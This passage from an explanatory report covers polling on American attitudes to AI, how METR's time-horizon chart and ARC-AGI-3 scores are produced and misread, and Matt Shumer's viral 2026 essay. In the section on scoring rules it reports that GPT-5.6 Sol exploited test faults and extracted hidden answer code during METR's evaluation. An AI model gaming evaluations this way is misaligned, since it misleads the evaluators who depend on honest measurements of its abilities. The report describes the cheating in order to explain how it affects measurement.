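| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545 US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The polls in this table do not form a single trend. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) cites a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. Adding that poll to the two later ones on pace would show the share rising to 71% by May, then falling to 64% by the end of September. These changes are far more likely to come from the three pollsters reaching different people and asking slightly different questions than from the Hugging Face breach and the industry's own warnings calming people down.

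Comparisons between age groups have the same problem. In May, YouGov found that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to think AI was moving too fast (79%, compared with 64% of those under 30). In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Two polls from different organisations can't establish whether young people changed their minds over the summer. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, since most surveys give only a snapshot.

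### How wording changes the result

Within about five weeks in the autumn of 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about human extinction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said very or somewhat concerned. Politico's poll offered a range of risk levels, and 55% to 65% of people in each country chose "moderate" or higher. Ipsos asked in October whether the risk of extinction was high, and 33% said it was.

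These answers are compatible. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well be somewhat concerned, call the risk moderate and deny that it is high. But writers can use the answers to tell very different stories. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), on the website Futurism, covered the Politico poll. Its headline was based on a question about how likely people thought extinction was, not how they felt. Across the six countries, only 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and about 26% chose the moderate risk. Roser, who is otherwise careful about wording, makes a smaller leap when he takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival.

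The two Ipsos polls show how much wording matters, even when the same company asks the questions. In September, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society. Three weeks later, in October, 57% called it bad for society. The difference is not good evidence that opinion worsened sharply in between, because about half of September respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, whereas nearly everybody in October chose a side.

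Support for a slowdown depends on what people are asked to give up. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued work on models that might bring great benefits to humanity, support for the pause dropped to about half.

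Poll sponsors can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, by choosing which trade-off to present. Groups on both sides of the regulation debate commission polls, including the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and Build American AI, which has industry backing. An advocate of regulation would like the Reuters/Ipsos question, in which 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. An opponent might ask whether competing with China is important, without mentioning safety. Slightly fewer than half of the people in the AP-NORC poll considered that a high priority for the government. That share may seem large on its own, but about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

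News organisations and universities care less than campaign groups about getting a particular answer, although they do want one that makes a good headline. The Future of Life Institute's survey prompted respondents more than any question in the table did, by telling them what many researchers expect from superhuman AI before asking about it.

### When the concern began

The safest way to see whether opinion has changed is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

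| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Fourteen of the 15 points of increase in the first row came between 2022 and 2023. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but this can't explain the later jump. The total has barely moved since 2023. The 2026 survey ended about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

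Quinnipiac's 11-point rise between 2025 and 2026 seems to contradict this, but both could be right if part of the rise was a return to an earlier level. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's comparison begins in April 2025, when opinion may have been unusually mild. Some of the change also came from people making up their minds. The share who gave Quinnipiac no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by only four points.

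Young adults are an exception. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also finds rising concern in this group and connects it with jobs. That would be understandable, since people starting their careers have the most to lose if companies hire fewer beginners.

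### Coverage, events and warnings

Public concern does not appear to have followed the tone of news coverage, as it should have if coverage were making people worried. Zhou and colleagues found that health coverage grew more positive during the same two years that Pew's measure of concern jumped and stayed high. Concern also rose between Quinnipiac's two surveys and between Gallup's two, even though reports of a slowdown came out in the interval, in August 2025. An article on whether larger models still bring large gains may not reassure people who mainly worry about their jobs. In the Quinnipiac surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

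Whatever its tone, coverage could still matter by drawing attention to AI. Zhou and colleagues quote an old observation from media research that the press is better at telling people what to think about than what to think. ChatGPT became famous between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, bringing AI into the news and onto people's phones at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of reading about AI from that of using it or seeing colleagues and students use it.

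The breach came too late to explain most of the public's concern about AI. It could have increased that concern, but the two poll series that cover the summer show little sign of this. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting more harm from AI was 55% in March and 53% in September. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI had a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest figure since the series began in March, but the rise was within the margin of error. The rise also can't show the breach's effect, because both polls came after it.

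One good objection to this reasoning is that this kind of question misses people whose worry deepened, since anyone already more concerned than excited in June had no stronger answer to give in September. The breach may also have made people worry about something new without changing their overall view. In October, 73% of Americans told Ipsos there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger on the list that The Pulse of NH reports. Determining whether the breach caused this would require a comparable figure from before July.

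The September warnings from company leaders raise the same difficulty. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down was a good idea. But 71% had already told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast, so the warnings may have given people a proposal that matched what they already thought. Earlier warnings may have had more effect on opinion. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The jump in Pew's results happened around then, but ChatGPT was also spreading at the time.

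None of the three explanations accounts for the growing split between the parties. Since 2023, concern has risen by ten points among Democrats and fallen by ten among Republicans, leaving the total in Pew's surveys flat. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

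Democrats and Republicans experienced the same breach and heard the same warnings, but they differ in their opinion of a president who favours rapid development and, according to The Pulse of NH, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In Pew's surveys, Democratic concern jumped in 2023, stayed level in 2024, and rose again in 2025 and 2026. This fits the idea that opinions of the president affect concern about AI, but it is only a correlation, and Democrats may have other reasons, such as a growing dislike of the companies' owners. Political loyalties probably now affect how people interpret AI news, but they can't explain the 2023 jump, when concern rose by about the same amount in both parties.

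American politics can't explain opinion in other countries either. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the September warnings. In Politico's poll, support for a pause was similar in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, and people in Europe and Canada were wary of rapid development whichever party they supported. Among Trump's voters, 44% favoured a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes both concern and excitement in a Pew survey of 37 countries, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

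### Whom people trust

In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. When Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 37% said no, 5% said yes, and 54% didn't know enough to answer. The questions are too different to show a trend, but the April answers suggest that the earlier lack of trust was often a lack of knowledge about who these people were.

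Gallup's measure of trust in business has changed less. In 2026, 27% of respondents trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but more than in 2023 or 2024. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a May poll in which large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine.

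People have little confidence in politicians on AI either. Two-thirds of respondents in the same CBS poll doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Democrats led Republicans by only two points on the issue, although Democratic supporters were much more worried about AI.

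### Concern and salience

These polls measure how concerned people say they are when asked about AI. They don't measure salience, which is how much AI matters to them compared with issues like prices, health care or immigration. A person can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI and never think about it when voting. To measure salience, pollsters can ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, or have them rank AI against other issues.

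Some poll answers suggest that AI matters less to people than the headline figures imply. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting harm from AI rose by 11 points, but Quinnipiac found no real change in how much people thought AI affected their daily lives, and only 21% said it affected them a lot. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. In October, 57% told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. People who think AI is a danger to society but helps them personally are unlikely to have that danger foremost in their minds.

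People also worry less about AI acting by itself than about more familiar dangers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. In the October Ipsos poll, twice as many people saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. Still, a third of the population is a large share for a fear that depends on losing control of machines, and about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control a priority.

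Data centres may have done more than anything else to turn concern about AI into a political issue. People can see and hear them, and associate them with their electricity bills. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they would oppose a data centre in their community, and most of those opposed mentioned electricity costs or water. RealClearPolling reports a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs as AI grows, and 21% about job losses.

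By late October, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, AI and data centres had become important subjects in close midterm races, including the Ohio governor's race and the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the administration's support for data centres. A voter in one of those states could therefore care a great deal about AI because of a nearby data centre, without having any opinion on whether AI models are helping to build their successors.

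## Why the pace of AI is hard to explain

Even careful reporting can't fully convey how fast AI is improving. The best-known measures are easy to misread, repeated doubling is hard to picture, and specialists who have seen the same results disagree about what will follow from them.

### What METR's chart measures

METR's chart of time horizons is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. A score of 70% on an easy test is hard to compare with 30% on a difficult one, but measuring each task by how long it takes a person puts both tests on the same scale.

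METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation makes the chart:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear goals, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
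3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model would then have an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task, but a 98% chance only on tasks of about 20 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability, so the last number is only an illustration. It does explain how people can reach opposite opinions of the same model. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, includes the argument that a 50% success rate is transformative for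 a researcher who checks every result and disastrous for a company that sends the results straight to customers.

The figure of 16 hours became prominent in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The hours measure how long a task would take a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works unattended for that long. An agent that completes such a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

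How long a model can keep running is different from its time horizon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, at under five hours. Both numbers can be right, because a model can spend a long time on a task that a person would finish quickly, or on one that it fails.

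### How people misread it

Early in 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's time horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) quotes the phrase and explains that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the magazine returned to the subject in November and said that people misread the chart because the measures are complex.

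The mistake comes partly from the name, not only from the complexity. A "16-hour time horizon" sounds like how long a model can work before something goes wrong. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, describes the chart this way, as a record of AI's "growing attention span" and of how long AI can work before it starts making mistakes. An investor who believed this would expect a model to be reliable until it reached its limit, but it can fail a five-minute task.

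A January post by METR (2026) lists other misreadings. A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to all other work. Horizons in mathematics are similar, but those for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work AI can take over, because the failures that remain are more complicated and take people longer to fix.

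METR compares the people whose times it measures to new employees or freelancers who don't know the project, and an experienced employee would often finish much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

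The chart's most dramatic points are also its least certain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that to estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its abilities. METR (2026) reported in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration that spring could have been a statistical artefact.

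Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Its tasks rarely penalise mistakes and never involve other people or agents, and the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. These are good reasons to distrust any single estimate, but they affect the trend less. If everyone METR tested took twice as long as a typical expert, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious, and METR acknowledges that it has no measured human times for most of those.

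METR has tried to fix some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives results from an enlarged set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that the best models could now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. A headline could truthfully report either the lack of useful designs or the growth in task length.

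### One model, several scores

The rules for scoring can matter as much as the model. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks had ruled out. METR calls this cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
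|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, METR can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out, but it considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

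Someone who saw only the last row would think that AI could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. eWeek put the uncertainty in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), which was probably the most accurate choice available.

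On 3 September ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

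OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after each move and had to work out the game again. OpenAI's customers use its models with the two settings on, and human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of what the product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with fully general intelligence should succeed with it too.

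The higher score spread further. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press then compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison, between 7.8% and 62.7%, still shows a very large improvement in about two months. Buntz (2026) included both results in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

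Even the fair comparison is easy to misunderstand, because the percentages measure how efficiently the model played compared with people, not the share of games it won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although ARC Prize found that people can solve every game in the test. A non-specialist who reads 62.7% as an exam mark will think that Astra did worse than people, when it may have done better. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of real life.

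### Why doubling is hard to picture

Suppose that AI can complete 1-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every four months. In four months it will be 2 hours. Someone who draws a straight line through those two points will expect one more hour every four months:

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 hour | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
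| Doubling | 1 hour | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

At month 8, the two forecasts are only an hour apart. By month 24, the straight-line forecast is less than one working day, while the doubling forecast is eight working days.

When people estimate exponential growth, they tend to guess too close to a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. The classic experiments are in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. In one, participants saw an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and had to estimate its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is around 22,000. Across the experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their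 estimates, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, when Covid-19 infections were rising fast. Participants perceived the growth as roughly linear. This time, instructions on how to avoid the bias helped, raising both people's estimates of how fast the virus was spreading and their support for social distancing. The bias can therefore be corrected, although a short-term improvement in a survey is weak evidence that people will recognise the next exponential trend by themselves.

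The wording of the question also matters. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found in 2020 that people made smaller errors about an epidemic when they read how often cases doubled instead of the daily percentage increase. The median answer was correct when the researchers asked how much time a safety measure would gain instead of how many infections it would prevent.

Forecasts of AI progress may be easier to compare when they give the time needed to reach a level of ability, rather than the level reached by a certain date, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would go from 1-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about 21 months. If it doubles every seven months, close to the long-run rate in METR's original paper, that would take about 37 months. Most people can understand a difference of 16 months. After two years, however,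 the same two rates would give tasks of 64 hours and 11 hours, which makes the forecasts look much further apart.

Charts can also hide the growth. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes up the same height, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths. About 84% answered a basic question about it correctly when the axis was ordinary, compared with about 41% when it was logarithmic.

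A good objection is that real trends can slow. The series in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments had a correct continuation, but no epidemic doubles forever. Infections slowed when people stayed at home or became immune, so a person who guessed far below the exponential forecast was sometimes closer to the truth. AI progress could slow too, for example if companies run short of chips or money.

METR has looked for such a bend and reports no sign of slowing. It found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But METR also explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would then imply very different ceilings, so the chart can't be used to predict where a bend will come. Some people may expect slower growth because they mistakenly extend a straight line, but others may forecast it because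 chips are scarce. The public's late dates for AI milestones therefore don't prove exponential growth bias.

Understanding doubling doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from about five hours and allowed for the possibility that growth had recently sped up. By early March, after Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, her forecast already felt much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She had assumed exponential growth, but with a doubling time that now looked too long. Small differences in doubling time can change a forecast a great deal. If task length doubles every 3.6 months instead of every four, the 64 hours in the table become about 100.

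The word "double" also causes confusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The speed of progress had nearly doubled once, whereas the length of tasks on the time-horizon chart keeps doubling. Similarly, a car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has doubled its speed, but that doesn't mean it will later reach 200.

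Rodriguez tells her audience that she finds "twice as fast" hard to grasp herself. She explains it with milestones: Claude took two years to go from a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo to a system that built an app alone, and only a year later AI helped to settle an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The milestones are vivid, but she chose them, and they would sound equally impressive if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range. Staff in the same investigation who had access to the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

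### What to make of experts who disagree

Some of the shortest well-known AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group in Berkeley. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed people at everything. Witkin quotes the group as calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Marcus thinks such extrapolations are worth little. In spring 2025, some people concluded from METR's chart that within a year AI would do "a reasonable job" on most messy tasks of over an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus doubted this because models still failed at things as simple as finding the letter "r" in "strawberry". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more specific objection. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a model of the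 physical world that would let it foresee the results of its actions and plan. He believes human-level intelligence will need a different design.

LeCun could be right that language models will never understand the world as people do, and the AI Futures Project could still be right that these models will automate AI research, which takes place mostly on computers. The most important disagreement about AI building itself is whether skill at tasks with checkable answers will carry over to choosing research directions and judging results.

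Forecasts also depend heavily on assumptions nobody can yet check. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting for whether each doubling comes faster or slower than the last. According to METR's January post, changing that setting alone moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, although many people had taken them to mean that general AI was five years away.

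The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This range accurately describes what specialists know, though readers may find it too wide to be useful.

New data have not brought the two sides together. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took METR's investigation of Anthropic to mean that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. About two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that METR's chart, at 80% success, implied task lengths 33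 times those OpenAI measured and 41 times those Google measured.

Naam is right that AI performs far worse on real work than on tests. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, which is far from completing half of all week-long tasks.

But the same figures show rapid improvement. In March the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. Naam finds slower growth partly because he looks at the tasks that agents complete reliably. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, but they support neither the view that AI already works like a researcher nor the view that it is improving only on tests.

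A layperson can't decide who is right about 2030, but can tell that someone who believes nothing has changed since 2023 is mistaken, because both camps can accept that models have become much better at software tasks with clear goals. Averaging the forecasts would also be a mistake. If some specialists expect automated programmers in 2028 and others in 2050, this doesn't make 2039 especially likely. It is more sensible to ask which decisions would make sense in both cases.

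Readers can also judge an expert's claim by the evidence the expert has seen. METR's conclusion about Anthropic deserves more weight than an opinion based on public charts, because METR's staff saw internal data. It is also stronger evidence than a company's own report that AI now speeds up AI research. However, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Forecasters who give probabilities and later publish their errors, as Cotra did, also make it easier to judge how much to believe them.

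### Advice for researchers who talk to the press

Shomir Wilson, who studies language technology at Pennsylvania State University, has written recommendations for colleagues in this position. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) covers words that imply thinking, expectations that the field can't meet, and ethical failures. NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that produced language models. The paper reports no experiments, and Wilson bases the advice on examples and earlier guides to science communication.

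Wilson recommends explaining what words such as "predict" or "reason" mean in context, replacing them where a plainer word would do, and describing the test behind a claim. He also advises researchers to acknowledge that people's metaphors are natural and then explain where they mislead, rather than scold people for using them.

This advice works well for METR's chart. If someone describes the chart as measuring "attention span", a researcher could agree that it looks like a record of stamina, then explain that the model succeeds about half the time on programming tasks that would take a skilled newcomer 16 hours. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also follows the advice, since it uses the word "cheating" but defines exactly which behaviour the word covers. For Astra, the researcher would need to describe the test, including the harness, because the number is correct but misleading without that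 description. Wilson cites a finding that performance figures alienate the public, so it may be better to explain what the games are like before giving the scores.

For ethical failures, he advises saying what should have been done differently and mentioning research that addresses the problem. METR's report partly does this for Sol. It notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and praises OpenAI for monitoring its models and sharing incidents. A non-specialist would also want to know how OpenAI could have prevented the behaviour.

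Wilson's advice on expectations fits the recent evidence less well. He worries about a repeat of the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. He suggests talking about older successes, such as spam filters, and about how long useful products take to mature, such as the decades between the first chatbots and today's virtual assistants. These examples help counter hype, but a researcher who relied on them in January 2026 would have encouraged the public to expect slow progress just as Cotra's forecast, which already assumed fast progress, was turning out too low.

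Wilson's recommendations don't cover exponential growth or how to present a divided field. If a reporter asks when AI will be able to do a week's work alone, a researcher could follow the Covid-19 studies and answer with a length of time. AI would reach that point about 21 months after it first managed 1-hour tasks if the task length doubles every four months, and after about 37 months if it doubles every seven. The researcher would then have to add that these figures apply to well-defined software tasks at a 50% success rate, and that some colleagues expect the trend to slow before then. A reporter with room for one sentence will probably print only the 21-month figure.

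## Warnings addressed to the public, and why they are believed or discounted

Some people in the AI industry bypass reporters and write to the public themselves. They can then say more than the one sentence a reporter might quote, but nobody checks their claims first. Readers have to decide alone whether the writer is knowledgeable and honest. The most widely seen attempt of 2026 came from Matt Shumer, the 26-year-old head of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite.

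### Shumer's essay

Shumer posted *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay of nearly 5,000 words, on X on 10 February 2026, five days after OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model. @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), a Japanese summary, reported over 80 million views by 13 February. Fanpage.it's Italian article *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull’IA* reported that 80 million people had read it, but X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people finish it. SeanZoR's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a summary on the programmers' site GitHub, recorded 39.7 million views on the first day but only about 107,000 bookmarks.

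Shumer first wrote the essay for his parents, as he explained in an interview that QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reproduces in part. He thought most good writing about AI was "written for nerds by nerds". His own argument needs no technical knowledge:

1. In February 2020 a few people worried about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were odd. About three weeks later the world had changed. AI is now at the same stage, and the change will be "much, much bigger than Covid".
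2. The change has already reached Shumer. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, which the AI has tested by clicking through it.
3. Programmers are only the first. Law, finance, medicine and other work done on a screen will follow within one to five years, and perhaps sooner.
4. Most people don't see this coming because they gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 or use free versions, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones.
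5. AI now helps to build the next AI, so progress will keep getting faster.

Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the version of his essay that Fortune published, omits the last step of the full essay's argument, which explains why programmers came first. mickmel's *AI is improving itself* quotes that passage. In it, Shumer writes that laboratories made AI good at coding because such an AI can help build a smarter version, which then writes better code. As proof, he quotes OpenAI's statement that a model was "instrumental in creating itself". He adds a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from building the next generation autonomously. He says that researchers call this process an intelligence explosion and that the people building AI believe it has started.

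Shumer quotes these sources accurately, but they don't support his conclusion. OpenAI had described employees using a model to find faults, which is AI-assisted development. Amodei was talking about the future. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier, and Shumer offers no evidence of that. A careful reader could check both quotations, find them genuine and still believe that the loop was already running.

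Some readers took Matt Shumer's essay to mean that AI was building or improving itself. In TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time*, a columnist wrote that he learned from the essay that AI had helped build itself, and that he pictured a robot building its own legs and chasing him around the room. Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* summarised Shumer as saying that AI was "even building the next generation of itself". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* says he noted that AI had become able to create self-improving systems. @IT treated OpenAI's sentence as a sign that a feedback loop like an intelligence explosion had begun. The essay therefore carried a stronger form of the claim to people who had probably never seen OpenAI's announcement.

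### The objections to it

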